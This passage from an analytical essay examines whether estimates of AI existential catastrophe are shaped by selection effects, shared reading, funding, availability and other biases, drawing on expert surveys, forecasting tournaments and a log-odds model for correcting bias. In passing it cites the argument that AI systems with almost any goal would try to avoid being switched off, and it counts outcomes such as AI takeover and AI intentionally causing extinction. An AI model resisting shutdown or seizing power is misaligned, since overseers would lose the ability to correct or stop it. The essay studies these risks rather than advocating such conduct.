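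Affiliation has a more predictable effect on what builders say about their own ability to control the danger. A chief executive who puts the risk at 25 percent and says that good choices can make it very small has a motive to believe the second claim, whether or not it is true. If the executive is too optimistic about control and the estimate reflects that optimism, the 25 percent is too low.

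## Selection and community among safety researchers

In surveys, the median safety researcher has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 30 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in general. Self-selection alone could explain most of that gap, because people who think the danger is small seldom build a career on preventing it. Agreement among safety researchers is therefore weak evidence that the risk is high, though it doesn't suggest that they are wrong.

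### What the surveys asked

The most recent survey, from February 2026, covered attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity. Before the meeting, the organisers asked them for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. The organisers gave no response rate.

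Secondary accounts shorten the question to "extinction", which makes the answers seem more extreme than they were. One respondent put extinction itself below 10 percent but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power. A safety researcher who discussed the results online gave AI a 35 percent chance of taking over within ten years and mostly agreed with a colleague that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies roughly a 9 percent chance of extinction. At least two respondents excluded from their estimates futures in which AI systems are in charge but human values survive. The question also covered every cause, so the 25 percent includes some risk from nuclear war and pandemics.

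Two older surveys asked about AI specifically. In 2021, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed people working on long-term AI risk at seven research groups, including OpenAI and DeepMind. Another team published a survey of a similar population that year.

| Survey | Responses | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI employee, 2021 | 44 (38%) | The future is drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
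| Second team, 2021 | 75 (56%) | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | 10% | 23% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 (rate not given) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The second survey counted misuse of AI as well as accidents, so its median should have been higher than that of the MIRI employee's survey, but it was a third as high. Differences in who took part explain some of the gap. Among respondents who named their employer, 5 of 27 in the first survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the second, and the median among MIRI staff was 70 percent. But respondents from the other named organisations in the first survey still had a median of 26 percent.

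The answer format may explain some of the remaining difference. The second team had people choose from a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. It also invited people from more organisations, some of which had other priorities. Safety researchers are evidently as sensitive to these survey choices as other groups, so none of these medians can be taken alone as the field's settled opinion.

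### What a field's median reveals

Suppose that people join a field only if they put the risk above 10 percent, and that nobody changes their estimate afterwards. The table shows two invented populations of 1,000 AI researchers.

| Estimate of the risk | Worried population | Calm population |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 900 |
| 15% | 240 | 40 |
| 25% | 180 | 30 |
| 60% | 180 | 30 |
| **Median of everyone** | **15%** | **1%** |
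| **Median of those who join** | **25%** | **25%** |

The field's median is 25 percent in both cases, although the typical researcher's estimate is 15 times as high in one population as in the other. More generally, if a share *q* of the population has estimates above the threshold, a share *q*/2 has estimates above the field's median. The median describes opinion among worried people but doesn't measure how many of them there are.

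The same calculation can be done with the 2023 ESPAI, in which 47 percent of AI researchers put extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. If the safety field were a random sample of those people, its median would be the estimate exceeded by half of them, or about 23.5 percent of all researchers. The middle half of ESPAI's answers spanned 19 points around a median of 5 percent, so the top quarter must have started between 19 and 24 percent. Admitting only people at 10 percent or above would therefore produce a field with a median of 20 to 25 percent, very close to what the Summit's organisers found.

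This doesn't prove that selection explains everything. The real threshold is less strict, since one Summit respondent answered 5 percent, and many safety researchers never worked in machine learning. Weaker selection combined with some influence from colleagues would give the same result. But sceptics can explain the high median without assuming that the community distorts its members' judgment.

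Beliefs about timing also affect who joins the field. The median Summit respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to automate more than 90 percent of jobs by 2033. A person who expects this in 2100 has much less reason to work on AI safety now. People who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a meeting like the Summit.

Selection doesn't show whether people had good reasons for their beliefs when they joined. A geologist who has strong evidence that a volcano is about to erupt may well join the team that monitors it. A survey of that team would give a high probability of eruption entirely because of selection, and the probability could still be correct. But because of selection, each member's estimate can't be counted as separate evidence. The same is true of the builders who joined a company because they were already worried.

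### Shared reading and repeated numbers

Colleagues who read the same books can make the same mistakes. If the errors in any two people's estimates have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* people's estimates is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 59 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is about three. The 0.3 is invented, but even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 59 to fewer than nine.

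There is direct evidence that people borrow estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some experts in the XPT defended their forecasts by saying they had based them on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 over a century. One participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied Joe Carlsmith's method of estimating the risk by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, but with their own numbers.

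Borrowing a method can also lower an estimate. The same participant suspected that Carlsmith's method tends to produce answers of around 5 percent whatever the truth is, because people who can't imagine a step clearly give it a probability near 50 percent. Six steps at 60 percent each, for example, multiply to 4.7 percent. If an AI catastrophe is very likely, everyone who uses the method would underestimate it.

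Safety researchers' answers vary widely, which suggests that they don't mostly repeat one another's numbers. The standard deviation in the Summit survey was 24 percentage points, about the same as among ESPAI's respondents. The Summit's answers were closer together in relative terms, with the 75th percentile 3.6 times the 25th, but that would happen even without copying if people only became safety researchers when their estimates were above some minimum.

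Members of the community don't seem to share one chain of reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants in the adversarial collaboration how their estimates would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. Six of the eleven concerned participants thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe less likely, because it would suggest that people can control powerful AI. The other five thought it would make one more likely. If they had simply absorbed a common doctrine, they would probably agree about something so basic.

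Safety researchers do not always know what their colleagues think, which makes it hard for them to copy a consensus. After the MIRI employee published the 2021 results, one respondent said they had expected a median of 10 percent on a question where the actual median was 20. Another person who works on AI risk had also predicted much lower answers. Two people are weak evidence, however, and the most worried participants in the XPT made the opposite mistake by overestimating how worried others were.

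One critic of the Summit complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, shown them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented the survey results as what leaders in the field believe. The critic thought the invitees represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. The dispute was mostly about which risks deserve more money, so it gives little reason to think the essays changed the 25 percent figure.

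### Money and standing

A safety researcher who decides that the risk is negligible loses the main reason for their job. Research on industrial toxicologists suggests that people's judgments tend to favour their employers, and there is no obvious reason why organisations that exist to prevent a catastrophe should be exempt. The field also depends on a few donors. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the funder's staff and the wider effective altruism community referred the concerned participants. When a funder's staff help choose who speaks for one side, researchers whose views the funder finds convincing are more likely to be heard.

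However, this motive gives people a reason to avoid very low estimates, but much less reason to prefer an estimate of 25 percent to one of 5 percent. A 2 percent chance of human extinction would justify far more safety research than is being done now. One of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

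The Summit respondents' spending preferences don't look especially self-interested. They leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI systems seizing power, while 73 percent wanted more spent on the danger of people using AI to seize power. Asked to choose up to three fields that most needed much more money, only 15 percent included technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. But respondents may have favoured neglected topics without thinking the others unimportant, and those who expected AI to automate most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger from AI itself. The fields they favoured most, including advocacy and policy, also employ people in the same community.

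Concern for one's reputation can also lower estimates. One respondent to an anonymous 2020 survey recalled feeling odd about answering 65 percent where they expected respected colleagues to say 10. They had also noticed themselves giving lower figures to people who might find high ones off-putting. If this were common, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements. A reader who compared the 2021 results with about 15 earlier estimates found no such pattern, since three earlier anonymous surveys had given fairly low figures.

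### Working with disaster scenarios

Safety researchers' work involves thinking about how AI could escape control, which should make that outcome easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely, an effect known as the availability heuristic. In ESPAI, mentioning loss of control in the question raised the average estimate by about a fifth. Years of work could have a much larger effect than a few words, but the effect would have to be enormous to raise an estimate from 5 percent to 25 percent.

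If this explanation is right, safety researchers should differ most from others about the scenarios they study. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about several outcomes by 2100, and the medians fit that pattern quite well. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and other researchers who know a lot about AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
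| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large drop in well-being | 2% | 4% |

The concerned group's estimate was 600 times the sceptics' for the first outcome, about 17 times for the third, and half the sceptics' for the fourth. General pessimism about AI can't explain this pattern. Frequent practice at imagining rogue AI could, but so could a considered belief that AI systems will develop dangerous goals, which is what the two sides were arguing about. Detailed work on a scenario can also make a researcher more aware of everything that would have to go wrong for it to happen.

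### Effective altruists in the XPT

The XPT allows a partial test of community influence because its organisers asked participants whether they had ever attended an effective altruism meetup. About 42 percent of the experts had, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have worked for over 200 hours in the previous year on causes related to existential risk (44 percent, compared with 11 percent of superforecasters).

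A good test would compare AI experts who had attended a meetup with otherwise similar AI experts who had not. The tournament's headline medians are grouped by field of expertise instead, but the possible size of the difference can be estimated. The final sample included 32 AI experts. If 42 percent of them had attended a meetup, 13 had and 19 had not. In the most extreme case, all 13 gave higher estimates of extinction than any of the 19, so the median of the 19 would be the tenth-lowest answer overall. If the 32 answers were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 in 1,000 and certainty, the overall median would be about 3 percent, as in the tournament. The median of the 19 would then be roughly 0.8 percent, compared with about 3 percent if attendance made no difference.

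The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, so on this assumption ties to effective altruism could explain most of the gap or none of it. The calculation also assumes that AI experts were as likely as the nuclear, climate and other experts to have attended a meetup, but they may have been more likely. Attendance is also a weak measure of community membership, since someone can go to one meetup out of curiosity.

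Other evidence suggests that the tie explains some of the gap. LEAP's broader panel of experts gave a much lower estimate of AI catastrophe than the XPT's experts. Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris that participants who worried about one threat tended to worry about the others, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. This would be expected if they came from a movement that takes all these threats seriously, but it could equally reflect a general belief that civilisation is fragile, or the view that AI will make the other threats worse.

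There is no sign that the community attracted people with poor judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts did about as well as the superforecasters on the questions resolved so far.

### How sceptics are selected

Low estimates come from selected groups too. Rosenberg and colleagues chose their sceptics partly for their low estimates. AI companies are unlikely to attract many people who think the work is intolerably dangerous, unless those people hope to make it safer. Superforecasters earned their title on questions where predicting little change is usually right, which may favour people who distrust dramatic predictions.

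Selection can understate a group's typical view as well as exaggerate it. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not join the XPT because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also thought some of the most alarmed experts might have stayed away because they would rather spend the time reducing the risks. About half the experts who started the tournament dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, although Karger doubted this had changed the overall estimates much.

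A commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, an online discussion of the XPT forecasting tournament, thinks the median risk estimate among all AI experts is probably lower than in the XPT's sample, because worried people are more likely to volunteer. But the commenter also notes that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, gives much higher estimates of AI risk than the superforecasters did. Samotsvety's members also chose to forecast on AI risk, so their estimates aren't conclusive.

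Safety researchers have usually read more of the arguments about AI catastrophe than other AI researchers have, which is a reason to listen to their explanations. It is a weaker reason to adopt their estimates of the risk, because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration learned the same arguments and still did not share their conclusion.

### People who changed their minds

Researchers who become worried after a long career in AI did not enter the field because of that worry. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, worked in the field for decades before they began to warn publicly about extinction in 2023. Their example shows that the arguments can persuade people with deep technical knowledge and a large stake in AI's success, but not how often this happens, because famous scientists who remain unworried get less news coverage.

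None of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration raised their estimates. Three lowered theirs because of how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, from 60 to 30 percent, 25 to 20 percent and 21 to 18 percent. People who gave high numbers only to show loyalty to their community would have had no reason to lower them when the news improved. But the concerned participants still gave far higher estimates than the sceptics, so lowering their estimates in response to good news doesn't show that the original ones were reasonable.

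Counting converts on each side would be misleading. Suppose 9,000 AI researchers are unworried and 1,000 are worried, and that in one year 1 percent of the unworried and 5 percent of the worried change their minds. That makes 90 new worriers and 50 new sceptics, so worry appears to be spreading faster than scepticism, even though the worried were five times as likely to abandon their view. The new sceptics are also harder to notice, because safety researchers who stop believing in the danger will often move to another field, and the next survey of safety researchers will miss them.

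## How far a known bias should move an estimate

Nobody has measured how much dread, a liking for AI, or the influence of an employer or community changes people's estimates of AI catastrophe. Anyone who suspects bias in a 25 percent estimate therefore has to guess how large a correction to make, and even a large one can leave a serious risk. If bias had tripled the odds, for example, the corrected estimate would be 10 percent. Other biases lower estimates, so correcting for every bias could raise the figure.

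### Doubting a source without disproving the claim

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways that new information can undermine a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, which may still be true. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock imagines an ornithologist, Herbert, who says that not all swans are white. If a reliable person then says that Herbert is incompetent, his statement is only weak evidence, but he could still be right by accident.

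Evidence of bias is undercutting evidence. If fear influenced a researcher's 25 percent estimate, that is a reason to rely less on the estimate, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. Proof that people could always shut down a dangerous AI would be rebutting evidence, because it concerns the danger itself.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim just because of where it came from. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany had one, but that is no argument against them, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. Debunkers make the same mistake if they conclude that AI catastrophe is unlikely just because frightened people believe in it.

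A debunking argument is legitimate if it concludes only that a particular person's belief is poorly supported. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, distinguishes whether someone holds a belief for good reasons from whether good reasons for it exist. A person who fears AI only because of a film has a poorly supported belief, even if a book they haven't read contains a sound argument for the same conclusion. Egeland also points out that an accidental cause isn't enough to discredit a belief. Someone who believes the Earth is round would have believed it was flat if flat-earthers had raised them, but this doesn't undermine their belief.

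Pointing out a bias does most to discredit an estimate when the estimate comes without reasons. If a company employee puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and gives no reasons, the listener can rely only on the employee's judgment, so anything that distorts that judgment matters. If the employee instead argues that AI systems with almost any goal would try to avoid being switched off, the listener can examine the argument, and the employee's fears and company shares have no bearing on whether it is sound.

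In most real cases, a reader can check some of what an author says but has to trust the rest, such as a judgment about how hard a technical problem is. Bias can also affect which arguments an author presents. A lawyer who calls only helpful witnesses can mislead a jury even if every witness tells the truth. Similarly, checking each argument made by a worried researcher or a sceptic wouldn't reveal the good counterarguments they left out.

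### Subtracting a bias

A simple model shows how much a bias of a given size matters. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, or p/(1 − p). The model assumes that bias adds a fixed amount b to the logarithm of the odds:

log(reported odds) = log(odds based on the evidence) + b

Adding to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds. If bias triples someone's odds, b is log 3, and dividing the reported odds by three corrects for it. A reported 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, which become 1 to 57, or about 1.7 percent. A reported 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, which become 1 to 9, or 10 percent.

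Working with odds avoids the negative probabilities that could result from subtracting a fixed number of percentage points from a small estimate. The table shows the model applied to three estimates, the lowest of which is the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI.

| Reported estimate | If bias multiplied the odds by 10 | If bias tripled the odds | If bias cut the odds to a third |
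|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.04% | 0.13% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 14% |
| 25% | 3.2% | 10% | 50% |

Even after correction for a tenfold bias, which would be very large, a 25 percent estimate is still more than eight times the superforecasters' uncorrected figure. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides' final medians were 20 and 0.12 percent, which differ by a factor of about 200 in the odds. Bias alone could explain that gap if it raised one group's odds 14-fold and lowered the other's by the same factor, but a single moderate bias on one side would leave most of the gap unexplained.

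When several biases affect the same person, the model adds their effects on the log-odds, so dread that triples the odds and an employer's influence that cuts them to a third would cancel out. The sceptical argument therefore depends on the premise that nothing else lowers high estimates by as much as a bias such as dread raises them.

A listener should also make a smaller correction when the bias might not exist. Suppose that, after hearing an estimate of 25 percent, a listener thinks it equally likely that the speaker is unbiased and that bias has multiplied the odds by ten. If the listener would otherwise trust the speaker completely, the right figure is the average of 25 and 3.2 percent, about 14 percent. Dividing the odds by three, as a compromise between no correction and dividing by ten, would give only 10 percent.

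The model also assumes that the speaker responds to evidence. If someone would say "25 percent" regardless of the evidence, perhaps out of loyalty to a community, a listener can't correct the estimate for bias and should ignore it.

### Why the size of the bias is unknown

The closest thing to a measurement of the bias comes from ESPAI, where naming loss of control in the question multiplied the odds by about 1.25. But the average answers to both versions could be far too high or far too low. Measuring the whole bias would require knowing what estimate an unbiased person would give on the same evidence.

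Track records may not help either. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare risks without anyone noticing. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent.

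If ε is the second forecaster's minimum, here 0.01, only a share ε of the events are less likely than that, so the two forecasters differ on very few questions. On those questions, the better forecaster's expected advantage under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common measure of accuracy, is about ε. Averaged over all questions, it is about ε². The effect of luck on average scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of questions, so N has to be around 1/ε⁴, or 100 million, before the better forecaster reliably comes out ahead. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, N has to be around a trillion.

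The calculation shows that overall scores are nearly useless for this purpose, but a more direct test would need far fewer questions. A forecaster who gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance should expect about three to happen. If those probabilities are right, there is only a 5 percent chance that none happens. A few hundred questions about rare events could therefore expose someone who says "1 percent" when the truth is one in a million. Applying the same error to AI would still be a guess, because the test would measure how that person handles rare events in general.

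### Biases that lower estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk, wrote the best-known catalogue of biases that affect judgments of global disasters. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because they have never experienced one. As evidence, he cites how people respond to the risk of floods. They often refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, and they seem to prepare only for losses up to those of the worst flood they remember. Dams and levees stop small floods, so people feel safer and take fewer precautions, and the rare large floods then do enough damage to raise average yearly losses.

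This is close to normalcy bias, the tendency to assume things will go on as they always have. Someone who has seen AI cause only minor accidents may assume it can't cause worse ones. However, the flood studies are about precautions rather than stated probabilities, a weakness they share with much of the evidence on dread.

Optimism bias, the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence suggests, should also lower estimates. People usually rate a risk to themselves as smaller than the same risk to others, and extinction would kill the person making the estimate. But people can be optimistic about their own health or driving and pessimistic about the world's future, so it is unclear how far this optimism extends to humanity.

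Yudkowsky also discusses insensitivity to scale. The largest catastrophes in written history killed tens of millions of people, and Yudkowsky suggests that much larger numbers, especially extinction, "trigger a different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child may remark that humanity perhaps doesn't deserve to survive. If so, they care less about extinction than its size warrants, but they don't necessarily think it less likely, so insensitivity to scale explains low concern better than it explains low estimates.

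Errors in combining probabilities can make an estimate too low or too high. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, which is 52 percent for seven independent events with a 10 percent chance each. Yudkowsky applies this to extinction, which could have many causes. People also overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen. If seven independent events each have a 90 percent chance, the chance of all seven is only 48 percent. An AI catastrophe could happen by many routes, each with several steps, so someone could make both errors in one estimate.

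Vivid detail can also raise or lower an estimate of catastrophe. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group judged the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break, and gave a significantly higher figure. This is the same conjunction fallacy as in YouGov's poll on extinction. A detailed story of an AI takeover may seem too likely for the same reason. Yudkowsky points out that a detailed reassurance that depends on five safeguards all working may also seem too likely.

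People may also underestimate catastrophic risks because nobody can observe their own species' extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records therefore make such catastrophes seem rarer than they are. However dangerous a planet is, anyone alive to study its past will find that no catastrophe has wiped out their ancestors.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is still evidence of safety. In Thomas's model, a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and each eruption may end all life. Survivors will tend to find fewer past eruptions than the true rate implies. But long survival also suggests that the true rate is low. A planet with a 1 percent chance of extinction per century has only about a 0.004 percent chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, while one with a 0.01 percent chance per century has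 about a 90 percent chance of lasting that long. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency of eruptions is a reliable guide to the true rate.

Thomas's argument is convincing, but the dispute hardly matters for AI. Whichever side is right, surviving a few years alongside today's systems is weak evidence about the risk from much more capable ones.

### Choosing which biases to cite

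With so many biases to choose from, anyone can find one that discredits an unwelcome estimate. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Yudkowsky writes that politically knowledgeable people are more prone to some biases because they have more ways to argue against facts they dislike, and that knowledge of biases can be used the same way.

People also see bias in others more readily than in themselves. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) reviews the research on this "bias blind spot". People judge whether others are biased by their behaviour, but judge themselves by introspection, which misses most biases. They also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so a well-informed person who disagrees with them must be biased. In one study, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than supporters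 did.

According to Ballantyne, before dismissing an opinion as biased, someone needs to know that a certain factor distorts judgments of this kind, that it applies to this person, and that nothing else counteracts it. A father who says his son played best in a music contest is probably biased, but he may also be a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. People seldom look for such facts about someone they disagree with. In the AI dispute, they may overlook the time safety researchers spend thinking about how likely a disaster is, or superforecasters' practice in correcting their own errors.

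Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk from AI, and say in a note that they left out the reasons for underestimates because they find them less persuasive. They justify this by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to defend the probabilities they rely on. That is a reasonable rule about the burden of proof, but it can't produce a best estimate, just as an acquittal for lack of proof doesn't show that the defendant is probably innocent.

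One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons, that the forecasting community overlaps strongly with effective altruism, also looks weak for the superforecasters in the XPT. Only 9 percent of them had ever attended an effective altruism meetup.

Evidence that someone has used biases selectively is itself only an undercutting defeater. If the person who called Herbert incompetent turns out to hold a grudge, Herbert's word regains some of its force, but Herbert may still be incompetent. Similarly, a sceptic's one-sided list doesn't show that the biases on it have no effect. It would be fairer to list the biases before looking at whether they raise or lower estimates, and then require the same quality of evidence for each. Dread and insensitivity to scale would then matter much less, because little of the evidence for them concerns the probabilities people assign.

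### When agreement counts

If biases in different groups are unrelated, agreement between the groups can make up for not knowing how large each bias is. Suppose a group would warn of a serious danger 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. Its warning triples the odds that the danger is real. A warning from a second, independent group with the same rates triples them again, to nine times the original odds.

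Now suppose there is a chance *c* that the second group merely repeats the first group's warning. The second warning then multiplies the odds by

(c + 0.6(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c))

This is 1.33 when *c* is 50 percent and 1.04 when *c* is 90 percent, so at 90 percent the second warning adds almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that combining forecasts doesn't improve accuracy if most of the forecasters share a bias. They also expect later forecasters to use the published XPT medians as a starting point. If later estimates cluster around 3 percent, that could look like growing agreement even if nobody has learned anything new.

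Agreement among people who share a source is stronger evidence when they check what they read. If a second group learned of the danger entirely from the first group's report, but would endorse a correct report 60 percent of the time and a mistaken one 20 percent of the time, its endorsement still triples the odds that the report is correct. The group has no new observations, but it has tested the reasoning. Reading the same material also doesn't always lead to agreement. The XPT's experts and superforecasters had the same briefing on AI and still disagreed widely.

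Agreement between groups is most informative when their biases should push them in opposite directions. For example, both sides in the adversarial collaboration thought AI very likely to surpass human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. A shared wish to make AI look more or less dangerous can't easily explain that. In ESPAI, industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5 percent, but this is weaker evidence. It suggests that working in industry makes little difference, but both groups have similar training and follow the same news, so a field-wide bias would affect them equally.

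### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that estimates of existential risk from AI have so little basis that governments shouldn't use them, whichever way people correct them for bias. Forecasters can justify a probability with past cases or a theory. Scientists use both for asteroids, extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones and using physics to estimate the damage. AI has no close past cases and no comparable theory, which leaves personal judgment, or what the two call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help, since they involve only current systems.

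They also argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard. They want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, rather than restrictions on AI development. They do support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects, where a good record on past questions is evidence of skill.

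*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, objects that people who avoid numbers still make estimates, since calling a risk negligible is just a less precise estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the reply asks by how much. To show how forecasts can help, it cites the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when news articles contradicted one another while the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34 percent in mid-December to 70 percent on 11 February. The example is better evidence for forecasting in general than for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because Russia had invaded Ukraine before and the answer came within weeks.

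The point about decisions is stronger. Suppose a policy costs C and would remove a share r of the risk of a catastrophe, and a government values the loss from that catastrophe at L. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the policy is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is greater than

C / (r × L)

If the policy costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, it is worth its cost only when that risk is at least 1 percent. A government that accepts these invented figures and rejects the policy as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 1 percent. It could also reject the policy because it considers the restriction illegitimate, whatever its estimate of the risk.

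The government still has to judge whether the true risk is above the threshold. With a reported estimate of 5 percent, the policy passes if bias has tripled the odds but fails if bias has multiplied them by ten. With a reported estimate of 25 percent, it passes in both cases. The size of the bias therefore matters only when plausible corrections move the estimate across the threshold.

For extinction, the threshold may be very low because the loss is so great. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner who acts on behalf of humanity, and conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety. In some cases where the risk can't fall to zero, the planner would rather not develop AI that can replace all human labour. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of reasoning and liken it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even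 a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. If the loss is large enough, almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice, and the estimate no longer affects the decision.

Their own test works for cheap measures, such as research or preparing for accidents, which can be worthwhile even if the risk is at the low end of the estimates. It helps less with expensive ones. One reader of their essay pointed out that a policy meant to suit a range of estimates should also work well if the risk is high, and a government that does only what would make sense at negligible risk may do far too little if the risk is 10 percent.
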